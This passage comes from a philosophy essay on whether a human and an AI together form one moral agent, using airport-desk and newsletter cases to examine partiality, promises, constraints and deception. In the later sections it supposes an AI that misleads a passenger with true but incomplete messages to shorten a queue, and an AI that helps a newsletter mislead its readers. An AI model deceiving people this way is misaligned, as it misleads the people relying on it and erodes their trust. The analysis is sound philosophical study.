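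Studies of cooperation are even less conclusive. In a public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that agents' cooperation began at roughly 40–60% and then declined, often more steeply when the game was in Vietnamese than in English. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that models built for explicit reasoning, such as o1, cooperated less than models such as GPT-4o. These models are now old, and an agent that stops contributing may still be able to take the group's perspective but expect the others not to contribute.

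Hi-Lo looks like a better test, but as Woodard notes, ordinary reasons can explain a player's choice of Hi if she has independent grounds for predicting what the other will do. A language model has learned a great deal about what people tend to choose, and people often know a good deal about their software. Suppose Ana loses contact with her AI. She has to send the only crew to either a 20-seat or a 40-seat plane, and the AI has to send the passengers to one of the two. If she knows that it always picks the larger plane, she can send the crew there without asking what "we" ought to do, just as she would if she were predicting the path of a conveyor belt.

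### How much can morality demand of a group?

A group that is itself a moral agent seems to get some constraints automatically. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015) argue in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* that groups can have the same kinds of obligation as individuals, including obligations to keep promises, avoid causing harm and be partial to those closest to them. Philosophers usually justify the prohibition on harm by the victim's rights or the general good. Neither justification depends on whether a person or a company does the harm, so a composite that was a moral agent wouldn't need any special history to be subject to the prohibition.

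However, Collins argues in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* that groups don't have personal permissions, like the pianist's permission to practise when he could do more good elsewhere. A duty can ask too much of a group's members without asking too much of the group. An organisation whose only goal is justice might serve that goal very well by working its staff to exhaustion. The staff can object, and their objection may cancel the obligation, but it counts in the way a bystander's objection would, because the organisation itself has lost nothing it cares about.

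A group may still have cherished projects of its own. Collins considers three reasons for protecting an individual's projects from morality's demands and argues that none of them works for groups:

- Garrett Cullity appeals to reciprocity. If I ought to help you contact a long-lost friend, it must be permissible for you to do so, and for me to pursue similar projects. But we don't generally think that anyone has to help companies with their projects in this way.
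- Liam Murphy appeals to fairness, since it is unfair to make some people give up their projects because others won't do their share. But treating oil companies fairly might mean requiring all of them to change their business.
- Bernard Williams and Samuel Scheffler appeal to the importance of a person's projects from her own point of view. Collins replies that a group forms its projects through a procedure that its founders imposed on it, whereas parents can't install a decision procedure in a child.

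The idea that groups exist to serve other people's ends can support opposite conclusions. Peter Singer says that art galleries needn't give their money to the global poor, because people set them up for a different purpose. Collins and Lawford-Smith reject the general form of this argument, that a group only has to do what its creators made it for. Collins later counts the fact that outsiders gave a group its way of deciding as a reason not to protect its projects. A group's purpose can limit what it is able to do now, but that doesn't give it permission to refuse, and the limit is usually temporary. A basketball team can't become a knitting circle overnight, but it could eventually.

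The point about founders is weaker for a composite with a long history. Maya set up the newsletter's procedure, but nobody planned its policy on anonymous sources, so the policy developed more like a person's convictions do. Still, if the newsletter had to drop a favourite series to print flood warnings, Maya and the readers might be disappointed, and their disappointment would count whether or not the newsletter had permissions of its own. It is hard to see who else would lose anything, so Collins is probably right that groups have no personal permissions.

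This still allows a group to have partialities. A hospital doesn't need a life of its own to have special duties to its patients. But a group's partiality then has to rest on what the group owes somebody, not just on its caring about them more.

### Three ways to acquire a partiality

These works suggest three ways a composite could come to have a partiality, although none lists all three. It could inherit one from a member, be assigned one by the people who set it up, or acquire one through its own dealings. To give Ana's desk the best chance of having a partiality, suppose it follows the revised rule, which lets Ana promise seats on the desk's behalf and has the AI fill the rest by medical need.

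Inheritance works reasonably well for Parfit's parents, because each brings a child into the arrangement and gets something for that child in return. The case for Ana's brother is weaker, because the AI has no relative for Ana to help in exchange. Her concern for him is also part of her private life, which Collins treats as external to the group even though she is a member. So the desk doesn't inherit her relationship to him when she works there. If she used a personal AI at home to find him a flight, the two of them would be favouring him, but her own partiality would fully explain it.

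Assignment is more promising. The airline could tell the desk to look after its own passengers first, much as a hospital assigns patients to a doctor. The desk would then have a reason to find seats for the family that a rival airline's desk wouldn't have. It would have no reason to favour Ana's brother unless the airline gave priority to all employees' relatives. That rule would be unfair in an evacuation, and the airline can't make it fair by assigning it. Even under a fair assignment, two rival desks that each put their own passengers first can leave both sets of passengers worse off, as Parfit's parents do with their children.

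An assigned partiality probably isn't the desk's own, either. The desk would lose its reason if the airline withdrew the instruction, whereas a mother's reason to look after her son doesn't depend on instructions. The simplest explanation is that the airline has special duties to its passengers and the desk carries them out.

The desk's own history is a better source. Suppose that on Monday, when Ben was running the desk with an older AI, the desk asked a woman to give up her seat for a patient and promised her the next one available. By Tuesday, Ana is back and the airline has installed a new model. Neither Ana nor the new AI has dealt with this woman, but the desk has, and the promise is in its log. So the desk has a reason to give her the open seat that it doesn't have for other passengers with the same medical need. That reason comes from the desk's promise, not from anyone's private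 life or a rule written about her.

The same test gives sensible results for the others. Ana's brother would have the same claim as the woman if he had given up a seat on Monday on the same terms, but being Ana's brother wouldn't strengthen it. The family has a claim on the desk if Ana promised the seats on the desk's behalf, as the revised rule allows. She couldn't do that in the original case, so the family's claim was on her, and perhaps on the airline.

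A partiality of this sort needs an agent that lasts. Collins and Lawford-Smith point out that some kinds of obligation require a stable identity over time, and the stability of the desk's identity depends heavily on its records.

The airline probably owes her a seat too, and a sceptic could say that the airline's obligation is the only one. Maya's newsletter has no parent company to take over its obligations. Suppose the newsletter promised a source that it would never print her name. After Maya retires and a new model replaces the old one, Leo and the AI have to keep that promise, though neither of them has ever spoken to the source. A rival paper might also have good reasons not to name her, but it wouldn't be breaking a promise if it did.

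## When do the composite's reasons differ from those of its members?

The newsletter promised never to print a source's name, so Leo and the newsletter's AI have to protect that source. But suppose a criminal threatens to kill Leo's daughter unless he prints the name. Because she is his daughter, Leo may now have decisive reason to break the promise, while the newsletter still has reason to keep it. The philosopher David Copp used a similar case in 2007 to argue that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members are.

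### The prime minister's excuse

In *The weak collective agential autonomy thesis*, Botting (2011) retells Copp's example of a gunman who will kill a prime minister unless she releases a dangerous prisoner. Only she has the power to release him, and when she uses it, the government acts. She has one obligation to keep him in prison and another to preserve her own life, and the second outweighs the first. (In Dietz's summary, outlaws are instead holding her child hostage.) The government has only the first obligation, because the gunman is not threatening the government.

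Copp calls an obligation *pro tanto* if it counts but other considerations can defeat it. An obligation *all things considered* still stands after we take everything relevant into account. He divides responsibility in the same way. An agent is responsible pro tanto for an act if there is a moral basis for praising or blaming her that would be enough if she had no excuse or justification. So the prime minister is responsible only pro tanto for the release, but the government is responsible all things considered.

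On the weak version of Copp's *collective moral autonomy thesis*, a group can be responsible all things considered when its members are responsible only pro tanto. On the strong version, a group can be responsible all things considered even if no member is responsible pro tanto. The prime minister's case supports only the weak version, because she did release the prisoner and needs an excuse.

Seumas Miller and Kirk Ludwig both rejected Copp's verdict, for different reasons.

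| | Is the prime minister responsible? | Is the government? |
|---|---|---|
| Copp | Only pro tanto | Yes, all things considered |
| Miller | Yes, but she isn't blameworthy | Institutionally, but not morally |
| Ludwig | Yes, and she is blameworthy, though we shouldn't actively blame her | Not over and above its members |

Miller says the prime minister has an all-things-considered obligation *as prime minister* to keep the man in prison, but we can excuse her *as an individual*. The other ministers didn't know what was happening and couldn't have stopped it, so they aren't responsible, and Miller concludes that the government isn't morally responsible either. Botting replies that this assumes a group can be responsible only if its members are, which Copp denies. Also, an obligation that considers only what matters to her as prime minister isn't an all-things-considered obligation, because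 she has one decision to make and her life is relevant to it.

Ludwig thinks anyone who takes the office accepts that its duties override her private concerns, but that depends on the office. We expect a soldier to risk his life for his post, though few of us expect this of a librarian. Botting sees no reason to assume that every government demands it.

Ludwig's other objection is more troubling for a composite of a person and an AI. In another of Copp's examples, Bob, Carol, Ted and Alice sit on a prison board that votes on a plan to improve security. Only Carol votes for it, and people are hurt in a riot that follows. Bob, Ted and Alice each had a good private reason to vote against the plan, so Copp blames the board but none of its members. Ludwig asks us to imagine that Ted is the board's only member and has the same excuse. If the board is to blame, he says, then surely Ted is, because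 there is nobody else to blame.

If Ana's AI isn't a moral agent, her desk looks much like Ted's one-man board. Botting answers that Ted's excuse is agent-relative, so it doesn't pass to the board even if he is its only member. This is more convincing if the board is more than Ted under another name. Suppose he missed the vote because his wife had gone into labour. The board has a budget and will have other members after him, so injured prisoners could reasonably demand compensation from it without thinking any worse of Ted. But if Ted had just started calling himself "the board", it would make no sense to blame the board and excuse Ted.

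Botting accepts the weak thesis but denies that it implies that groups are agents in their own right, because we can still explain a group's responsibility by the moral properties of its members. So someone can agree with Copp about the prime minister without accepting that there is a further agent alongside her.

### Two strangers and a child

Dietz gives a simpler case, Rescue Mission, which involves no public office. You and I are about to save two strangers, and you can't do it without me. I then learn that my child is in danger too, and there isn't time for both rescues.

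I have a reason to save the strangers, because two lives matter more than one from a neutral point of view. I may have a further reason to do my part in what we ought to do. But my reason to save my own child outweighs both. The two of us together have the same neutral reasons, but we don't share my reason to save the child, because the child isn't *ours*. Dietz concludes that we ought to save the strangers and that I ought not to do my part. He uses "ought" to mean what each has most reason to do, which may not be the same as a moral obligation.

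The strangers will live if I help and die if I don't, so I can't excuse myself by saying that my contribution makes no difference, as people often do in collective efforts.

We could avoid the conflict by denying that anyone has special reasons to care for their own children. Dietz thinks this gives up too much, though he admits that people who already reject agent-relative reasons can count avoiding such conflicts as an advantage of their view. A milder proposal is that group membership always overrides partiality. But if I may leave two strangers to die for my child's sake when I am alone, it is hard to see why setting out with a colleague should change that.

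Dietz (2016), in *What We Together Ought to Do*, uses an example adapted from the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show what we would lose by denying that groups have reasons. Two industrialists each own a stock of a chemical. If both release it, they will reverse global warming. If neither does, warming will kill millions. If only one does, the result will be far worse than warming. Suppose both refuse, and each would refuse whatever the other did. Neither ought to release the chemical, since the other would not. Yet together they have let millions of people die when they could easily have prevented it.

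Dietz's explanation is that they *together* ought to have released the chemical. A rule requiring each to do what would be best if everyone did it would make their refusal wrong, but it would also require one of them to release the chemical alone, which would cause a catastrophe. Releasing it together would have been good, as rain would be in a drought, but unlike rain it was within their control. Dietz seems right that a list of individual duties leaves something out.

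### Passing reasons up, or cancelling them

A less drastic response is that the group inherits my reason, so we have a reason to let me save my child. Dietz replies with a case in which the mission would save your two children instead of two strangers. If the group inherits its members' reasons, it inherits your reason to save your two children as well as my reason to save my one, and yours is presumably stronger. So we still ought to carry out the mission, and I still ought to leave it and save my child.

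Alternatively, my reason might cancel the group's, in which case the group should disregard any plan that a member has decisive reason not to join. But suppose we could also spend the day playing checkers. Surely we ought to save the strangers instead. Nothing is wrong with checkers that could explain this, so we must have some reason to save the strangers.

Dietz allows that one could avoid this conclusion by holding that reasons are always comparative. We could then have a reason to save the strangers *rather than* play checkers without having a non-comparative reason to save them. This view is controversial, and it seems contrived here. Saving the strangers is better than playing checkers because it saves two lives, and it does so even if my child is in danger.

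Dietz also considers Collins's proposal that a group has no obligation to do something if a member isn't morally permitted to do her part. That would remove the group's obligation in Rescue Mission if I am forbidden to abandon my child. But if the mission would mean my own death instead of my child's, I may be permitted to go even though I have strong reason not to. In that case, we can't infer anything from the proposal about what the group ought to do.

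Collins and Lawford-Smith see no good reason to give members' obligations priority over the group's in every case. A judge's promise to play tennis this afternoon doesn't reduce the court's duty to hear a case.

### The leaky lifeboat

*Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* (Björnsson 2019) raises the most serious objection. In its example, fifteen children are playing on air mattresses when the wind starts blowing them out to sea. Three of them have a parent on the beach. Each parent can swim out and save one child, or any two parents can launch a lifeboat and pick up all fifteen. The three parents are clearly obligated to save all the children.

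Now suppose the boat looks leaky. It would in fact hold, but the parents can't be sure of that, and if it sinks, they will have lost their chance to swim to their own children. Björnsson assumes that each parent's duty to her own child outweighs the chance of saving everyone, so she may join the attempt but doesn't have to. He thinks that the three parents then have no obligation to save all fifteen, because we can't demand of a group what we can't demand of its members.

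Björnsson and Dietz both observe that a parent's special duty wouldn't give an independent group a reason to let other people's children drown. Dietz infers that the group and the parent can have conflicting reasons. Björnsson infers that this case involves only demands on three parents who could act together, and no independent group with duties.

Dietz replies that the group may well lack an *obligation* to save the other children, but that it's implausible that it has no *reason* to. The reply works, but it concedes a lot, because the most familiar agent-relative principles, those about promises and constraints, concern obligations. Björnsson also makes an exception that matters for Ana's desk. He says that if committees and similar bodies have real moral obligations, it is because they come close to being moral agents. So an unorganised pair may have reasons that conflict with those of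 its members, but it probably has to be something like a moral agent itself to have *obligations* that conflict with theirs.

### Why the group and the member can't both be rational

Dietz argues that if he is right about Rescue Mission and everyone knows what they ought to do, something else goes wrong. His argument relies on *enkrasia*, the requirement to intend to do what you believe you ought to do, all things considered. Someone violates it if she sincerely believes that she ought to see a doctor today but doesn't intend to.

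1. Enkrasia applies to groups as well as to individuals.
2. I believe that I ought to save my child, so if I am rational, I intend to.
3. We believe that we ought to save the strangers, so if we are rational, we intend to.
4. If we intend to do something that requires my part, I must intend to do my part.
5. I can't rationally have two intentions that I know I can't both carry out.
6. So if the group is fully rational, I am not, and if I am fully rational, the group is not.

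Either could be fully rational without the other. The conflict also disappears if you could manage without me, since we could then intend to save the strangers without my intending to help. Similarly, a country can plan a war even though many of its citizens refuse to fight, because it doesn't need those particular citizens. The conflict also disappears if we would fail even with me, because a group can't intend to do what it believes it won't do.

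Dietz expects the situation to feel paralysing. When I think about what I ought to do, I decide to go to my child, but when you and I think about what we ought to do, I decide to go with you. Blomberg and Petersson describe this as switching between two perspectives, "I" and "we". They think obligations are relative to a perspective, so if I can switch, there may be no final answer about whether I may leave.

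Rescue Mission differs from ordinary conflicts between people because one of the conflicting agents is part of the other. Suppose Antigone ought to bury her brother and Creon ought to stop her. They can't both succeed, but Creon's intention doesn't require Antigone to intend anything, so neither faces an internal conflict.

If my career conflicts with my moral duties, I can ask what I have most reason to do overall, because both sets of reasons are mine. Dietz doubts that we can do this when my reasons conflict with the group's. I have already taken into account any reason I have to do my part, and the group has already weighed its own reasons. To weigh the results against each other, we would need a third agent who had both sets of reasons, and it's hard to see who that could be. Blomberg and Petersson similarly reject Schwenkenbecher's view that each person can choose between "I" and "we"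 by asking which option is morally best, on the grounds that there is no neutral position from which to ask this.

It seems harsh, though, to call the group irrational for not intending the mission. If everyone knows that I will go to my child, the group knows that the mission won't happen, and by Dietz's own principle it then can't intend it. Blomberg and Petersson's work suggests that when we ask what *we* ought to do, we shouldn't treat a member's willingness as a fixed fact, because it is one of the things we are deciding. Similarly, someone who says that she can't intend to see a doctor because she knows she won't go is still being irrational.

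That answer is fair when a member is lazy or stubborn, but less fair when she has decisive reason to refuse, because no amount of further deliberation together ought to change her mind. The group has then failed to do what it ought to do, but its failure is more like a leg giving way than weakness of will.

### Four nights at Ana's desk

None of these philosophers applies the argument to AI, so the following cases are new. Suppose Ana's desk follows the revised rule, which puts the desk's promises first and medical need second. A passenger can board only if the AI releases a seat and Ana signs for the passenger, and no one else can sign tonight.

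- **The brother.** Two patients will die unless they get on the last flight. Ana's brother is having a severe allergic reaction in the car park, and she has his adrenaline. If she goes to him, she won't be back in time to sign.
- **The records.** A hospital will accept an unconscious patient only if it receives her medical records tonight. The law and the airline both allow the desk to send them in an emergency. The AI's maker has forbidden it to disclose anyone's records without consent, and only the AI can open the file.
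- **The next seat.** The desk promises a passenger the next free seat if Ana confirms that he is eligible and the AI confirms that a seat is coming. Each says yes to its own question but thinks the other is wrong, so neither would have made the promise alone. The system sends it automatically. A seat does become free, but by then a slightly sicker passenger has arrived.
- **The adviser.** Everything is as in the first case, except that the AI only gives Ana information and she makes every decision herself.

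| Case | The pair has most reason to | Ana has most reason to | The AI, if it has reasons, has most reason to | What this assumes about the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brother | Board the two patients | Go to her brother | Give the seats to people she has already signed for, once she leaves | It has reasons of its own and doesn't acquire her family ties |
| The records | Send the records | Help to send them, or persuade the hospital to do without | Keep the file closed | It has reasons of its own, and a restriction on one member doesn't bind it |
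| The next seat | Seat the man it promised | Seat the sicker passenger, unless the desk's promise changes this | The same as Ana | It can make promises |
| The adviser | Go to the brother, since its reasons are Ana's | Go to her brother | Nothing separate | It isn't a group agent |

The first case moves Rescue Mission to an airport and assumes that a brother's life, like a child's, can outweigh two strangers' lives. Ludwig would say that Ana's office requires her to stay, so the case also assumes that the airline lets staff leave in a family emergency. This permission gives the desk a reason not to punish her, but no reason to prefer that the patients miss their flight.

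Ana should go to her brother in both the first case and the last, so treating the pair as an agent doesn't change what she ought to do. Dietz would predict this, because he argues that a group's reasons to do good never make a difference to what an individual ought to do. Ana already had a reason to save the two patients because their lives matter, and she would be counting their lives twice if she treated belonging to the desk as a further reason to save them. The cases differ in who has fallen short. In the first case, the patients' families could say that the desk ought to have boarded them and still think that Ana was right to go. In the last case, if she was right to go, the pair did nothing it ought not to have done.

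### A refusal or a locked cabinet?

The records case reverses the roles. A pacifist who drives a lorry for the army may have decisive reason not to carry ammunition, but this doesn't give the army a reason to leave it behind. Likewise, the desk may have most reason to send the records even if the AI has most reason not to. The maker's rule forbids disclosure only by the AI, so there would be no conflict if Ana could open the file herself. But she can't, so the desk ought to send the records even though the only member able to send them ought not to.

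This assumes that the restriction gives the AI a reason and isn't just a fact about how it works. If the AI can't open the file without consent, it is more like a locked cabinet. The desk then can't send the records, so it can't be obligated to send them.

Blomberg and Petersson distinguish people who are unable even to try to do something from people who are merely unwilling. Suppose a rescue from a burning building needs two people. If one has a phobia of fire that leaves her unable even to try to enter, the two of them can't carry out the rescue. If she is merely unwilling, they still can, and they may be to blame if they don't. An AI's refusal could be of either kind. If the AI recognises the emergency, considers whether the rule should apply and keeps the file closed on principle, it resembles the unwilling rescuer. If its training prevents it from ever trying to open the file, it resembles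 the person with the phobia. Ana might see the same message on her screen in both cases, so she may not be able to tell whether the desk has failed to do what it ought or was never able to do it.

### A promise that neither member made

In the case of the next seat, the pair's reasons come from its own promise. Collins and Lawford-Smith rely on the view that promising is a *normative power*, an ability to create obligations for oneself and rights for others by saying so. Philosophers who hold this view usually justify the power by the interests it serves. David Owens appeals to our interest in having authority over what other people do, and Seana Shiffrin appeals to our interest in forming close relationships on equal terms.

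Collins and Lawford-Smith argue that groups can have such interests too. A group with a decision procedure can have aims, and it has an interest in fulfilling them. We already hold political parties to their election pledges and companies to their advertisements. The group also needs a way to assign its members roles that together are enough to carry out its decisions. The rule at Ana's desk does this by assigning the AI to release the seat and Ana to sign.

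A looser joint promise doesn't need a group agent. Suppose a couple tell their neighbour, "We'll feed your cat." If one forgets, the other has to do it. Björnsson allows that an individual's obligations can depend on the importance of keeping a joint promise, and this seems enough to explain why the cat gets fed. This explanation doesn't fit the desk well. If the AI can't have obligations, the whole demand falls on Ana, who made no promise and thought that no seat was coming. It makes more sense to say that the desk made the promise, if it can make one.

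Ana may still have to help the desk keep its promise. Dietz holds that if we together have a reason to do something, each of us has a reason to do our part, but only if the others will do theirs. He also thinks that some collective reasons, unlike reasons to do good, can change what an individual ought to do. A promise is a plausible example. Ana had no reason of her own to favour this passenger, so adding the desk's reason to hers doesn't count the same reason twice. If the AI will release the seat to him, she has a reason to sign for him, and that reason may outweigh a slight difference in medical need.

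Jedenheim argues that Dietz's principle about cooperating members has counterintuitive implications, so it may need revision. But it would be very odd if the desk could make a commitment to the passenger while nobody who worked there had any reason to act on that commitment. If some such principle is right, Ana's reasons differ from the desk's only until she takes into account that she is part of the desk. In the first case, they still differ after she does.

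### If the AI has no reasons of its own

If the AI in the records case has no reasons, nobody is torn between two things they ought to do. Ana wants to send the file, and the AI is just an obstacle. If the software switched back and forth between two instructions until someone restarted it, that would be a fault, not a failure of enkrasia.

The case of Ana's brother is harder because Ana is the one who might be torn, and she has plenty of reasons. Whether she faces Dietz's conflict depends on whether there is a "we" that ought to board the patients. On Blomberg and Petersson's account, that "we" exists only if the AI is a moral agent too. If it isn't, Ana just has her own reason to save the patients and a stronger one to save her brother, and she weighs both in a single decision. Dietz's 2016 account covers sets of persons who can make a sincere agreement and trust each other to keep it,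 so it wouldn't obviously apply to Ana and the AI either.

Collins and Lawford-Smith require only a group-level procedure that can process moral reasons, which human members can design and supply with those reasons. Ana's desk might therefore qualify even if its AI understands nothing about morality. The desk could then have most reason to board the patients while Ana has most reason to leave.

Even so, the argument for paralysis has a problem at its fourth step. If the desk can intend to board the patients only when every member it needs intends to do their part, then it can't intend anything that requires an AI without intentions. We could exempt the AI as equipment, like a lifeboat's engine. But then Ana is the only participant left, and the case becomes the one in which the AI is an adviser.

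Alternatively, the desk's intention might consist in its rule, its log and the preparations under way, regardless of what the AI intends. Brouwer and colleagues take a similar view of the airport door that closes by itself. But if the desk can intend something without the AI intending its part, it is no longer clear why Ana has to intend hers. She could already be running to the car park while the log still has the entry "board both patients at 9.40". The desk would fail to do what it intended, and would have to change its plan once the log recorded that she had gone, but neither she nor the desk would have been irrational.

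Ana might still feel torn. Blomberg and Petersson report experiments in which people came to identify with a group because they belonged to the same community, shared a fate or had talked face to face. An AI that writes "we have four minutes" may have some of the same effect on her, although it doesn't share her fate. That feeling could make it harder for her to leave, but it wouldn't show that the desk has a reason for her to stay.

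## Does treating the pair as one agent change which wrongs it may commit?

Suppose Ana has promised Ruth seat 1A on tonight's flight. Her AI, with the airline's permission, has promised Sam 14B and Tess 14C, and the three promises matter equally. Then a patient on a stretcher joins the waiting list. He could safely wait for the next plane, but the AI is about to give him 14B and 14C under its rule about medical need. Ana can stop this only by giving him 1A, which has room for a stretcher.

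A constraint on promise-breaking forbids an agent to break one promise to stop someone else from breaking two. If the agent is Ana, the promises to Sam and Tess are someone else's, whether the AI's or the airline's, and she should keep the seat for Ruth. If the agent is the pair, all three promises are its own, and the constraint doesn't settle what the pair should do, because it concerns breaking a promise to prevent violations by others.

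The pair also has an option that Ana lacks. She has to take the AI's plan as given, but the pair can change the plan, leave 14B and 14C alone and keep all three promises. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, considers a similar problem for one person, who will wrong two people tomorrow unless she wrongs one today, though she could refrain from wronging any of them. He thinks she should refrain today, because that is part of her best option. Likewise, the pair can't excuse breaking its promise to Ruth by saying that one of its members would otherwise have done something worse.

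### Breaking one promise to keep two

In the harder case, somebody has to lose a seat. Suppose the captain has already taken the patient on board, and the patient must lie across either seat 1A or seats 14B and 14C.

Portmore discusses a man called Joe, who has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house but can help only Mark or both Bill and Frank. Intuitively, he should break his promise to Mark. But if it was David who promised to help Bill and Frank, Joe shouldn't break his promise to Mark so that David can keep his. Portmore thinks this is because we have a special responsibility for our own actions and promises. If he is right, Ana should keep 1A for Ruth, while the pair should give it up.

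The answer depends on how we state the constraint. Hammerton lists four rules under which Sylvia should take the last cab, but they lead to different conclusions when all the promises are her own. Here they are, applied to the desk.

| Rule | All three promises fall due now | Ruth's falls due now, the others next week |
|---|---|---|
| Don't break promises | Any choice is wrong | Any choice is wrong |
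| Don't break promises when you are able to keep them all | No verdict | No verdict |
| Break as few of your promises as possible | Break Ruth's | Break Ruth's |
| At each moment, break as few as possible at that moment | Break Ruth's | Keep Ruth's |

Hammerton rejects the first two rules because they give no advice in cases where common sense expects some. The third gives Portmore's answer. The fourth, which concerns the present moment, is awkward for a pair. Someone acting alone often commits her wrongs one after another, so the rule stops her from breaking one promise now to keep two later. But Ana and the AI can break promises at the same time. Under the fourth rule, Ruth would lose her seat if the AI was about to give away the other seats at the same moment, and keep it if the AI was slower. It is hard to see why her claim should depend on the AI's timing.

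### Killing one to avoid having killed five

Most people's intuitions change when the wrong is killing. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, discusses a doctor, first imagined by Judith Thomson, who has caused organ failure in five patients. He can save them only by killing a healthy patient for the organs. If he doesn't, he will have killed five people, but he still has no more right to kill the healthy patient than any other doctor. In an earlier example by Kamm, a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots someone else and puts the body over it. She thinks he may not do that either. If constraints were meant to minimize the agent's own killings, he should shoot, so she concludes that they protect victims rather than keep the agent from killing more people.

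Portmore agrees about the bomber but explains the case differently. In his view, the constraint is against treating people as mere means, roughly, using them for a purpose without their consent when they could reasonably refuse it. The bomber has already treated the five that way and cannot undo it, but he can still avoid doing it to a sixth person.

Other philosophers disagree about whether a person may violate a constraint to reduce her own total number of violations. Côté (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, argues from the consistency of a person's choices over time that we have a duty to minimize our own violations. Christa Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, rejects "mere agent-relativity", her name for the view that people may violate a constraint for this reason. She proposes a constraint that is relative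 to the time as well as to the agent. Steuwer thinks that the relation between an agent and her would-be victims explains why she may not commit one violation to avoid committing several others.

None of them discusses a person and an AI, but suppose Vera's drone planted the bomb. If Vera and the drone are separate agents, Vera may not shoot a bystander to stop the drone from killing five people. Kamm and Portmore would still forbid the shooting if the two are one agent. Only a view like Côté's might make what the pair may do different from what Vera may do.

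Even on Portmore's view, the difference could matter when the numbers are large. He thinks that murdering one person could be right if it were the only way to prevent hundreds of murders by others, or dozens of future murders by oneself. He offers these numbers only as illustrations, but they imply that if the drone's murders counted as the pair's own, preventing far fewer of them would be enough to justify the pair in committing one. This should alarm people who worry about what a military AI might do, because treating the officer and the AI as one agent would make it easier to justify murdering a bystander.

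Suppose an AI is driving an airport shuttle when the brakes fail, and the shuttle is heading for five people. Ana can throw a switch that sends it down a side road, where it will kill one. Philippa Foot thought that the driver of a runaway tram may turn it towards one person, because he is choosing between killing five and killing one. Thomson agreed about the driver, but argued in 2008 that a bystander may not turn the tram, because he would be killing one person when he could let five die. If Thomson is right, Ana may not throw the switch if she is a bystander, but if she and the AI are driving the shuttle as a single agent, the pair may turn it.

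Kamm's lecture complicates this contrast. She thinks that a driver who has fallen off his trolley and landed beside a switch may still turn it, even though he is now only letting the five die, because otherwise he will become their killer. That could apply to Ana without a composite if she had started the shuttle herself. Kamm also defends Thomson's earlier view that even a mere bystander may turn the trolley. But she points out that the driver may not press a button that topples a man from a bridge into the trolley's path, even though this too would mean killing one person instead of five, so the pair couldn't do that either.

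Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, gives an example that involves a pair. The Joker is using a trolley to kill five people. Bruce could stop it by pushing a very heavy man off a footbridge. If he doesn't, his sidekick Robin will push two lighter men off another bridge. Bruns thinks Bruce should not push anyone, because all the potential victims have a moral status that forbids sacrificing them in this way. Bruns doesn't ask whether Bruce and Robin form a single agent, but on his account it wouldn't matter, because the men's status would forbid the pair to push them just as it forbids Bruce.

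Bruns infers that constraints are agent-neutral in substance. *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) similarly denies that bystanders should hope an agent will wrongly kill one person to save five. If this is right, it matters much less who counts as the agent when the wrong is killing. It could still matter for promises, which bind only whoever made them.

### Two true statements

The acts that make up a wrong can also be split between the two members so that neither commits it. Suppose Ana promises seat 4C to a passenger at the counter just as the AI promises it to another by text message. Hammerton holds that someone who makes promises she can't keep does wrong when she makes them. Ana and the AI each made only one promise, about a seat that was free, but the desk made two and couldn't keep both.

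Deception can work the same way. Omar is deciding whether to take the last bus. Ana tells him that a plane lands at six, and the AI texts him that he is first in line for the next passenger flight. Both statements are true, but the six o'clock plane carries only freight, and the next passenger flight is tomorrow. Omar concludes that he will fly at six, so he doesn't take the bus.

Neither Ana nor the AI has lied, because neither has said anything false. But one can deceive someone without lying, by intentionally giving him a false belief. If Ana knew what the AI would say and chose her words to fit, she alone deceived Omar. If nobody intended to mislead him, he was misled by accident. The troubling case is one in which Ana and the AI each see what Omar will conclude, each add their half because it will shorten the queue, and each can say afterwards that everything they told him was true.

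Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a case in which a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current running through each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in agony, but none of them could feel the difference any one torturer makes. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On this view, each torturer acts wrongly, and there need not be a further agent made up of all thousand.

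Ana has less of an excuse than the torturers, because her contribution isn't too small to notice. If she hadn't mentioned the plane, Omar would have caught the bus. Her only defence is that what she told him wasn't a lie, and that is a poor defence if she knew what he would conclude from it.

### Blaming the system

Working with an AI also gives Ana a way to hide her own responsibility. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham call this kind of wrong *agency laundering*. Someone launders her agency when she has a technology or process take some action, then lets this obscure her responsibility and deter others from demanding an account when things go badly. The paper applies the idea to Facebook's automated advertising suggestions, Uber's driver interfaces, and algorithms that evaluate teachers or assess the risk posed by people awaiting sentencing.

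If Omar complains and Ana tells him that the system sends those messages automatically, she may be laundering her agency. This would be wrong even if his false belief had been an honest mistake, because it would keep him from finding out who should answer for it. The profit dial in Köbis and colleagues' experiments let people cheat without asking the machine to lie, and laundering also lets them avoid questions afterwards.

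There is a good case for closing these gaps by applying the constraint to the pair. Omar received two messages from the same desk, and he shouldn't have to work out who wrote which before he can complain. A rule against deception that applies to the whole desk also requires somebody to check the messages together. If Ana and the AI each only have to avoid lying, both can comply without reading what the other wrote. The pair also can't excuse itself by blaming the AI, because the AI is part of the pair.

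But Ana could then say "the desk did it" instead. Someone who wants to hide her own part in a wrong would welcome a composite agent that takes the blame, especially one that can't be penalized by losing pay.

Christopher Kutz offers a way to close most of the gap without a new agent. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that people are accountable for what they do together when they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much difference each of them makes. For example, the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945 involved so many aircraft that a single crew's bombs made hardly any difference. Kutz holds each crew member accountable for the city's destruction because each intentionally did his part in it.

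Kutz was writing about people, but his account suggests a constraint against joining in a deception, which could bind Ana. The constraint is agent-relative because it forbids her to supply her half even if doing so would stop two other desks from deceiving their own passengers. It applies even though her half is true. If the AI has no intentions, there may be no joint deception for her to join, but then she alone is deceiving Omar, using the AI as a tool.

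Complicity can't explain every case, because it requires someone to take part intentionally. Suppose Maya writes the headlines for her newsletter and the AI writes the captions, and neither sees the other's work. A layout program tests different combinations and keeps those that attract the most readers. The misleading combinations do best, so after a few months the newsletter regularly gives people false beliefs. Yet every headline and caption is true, and neither Maya nor the AI intended this result.

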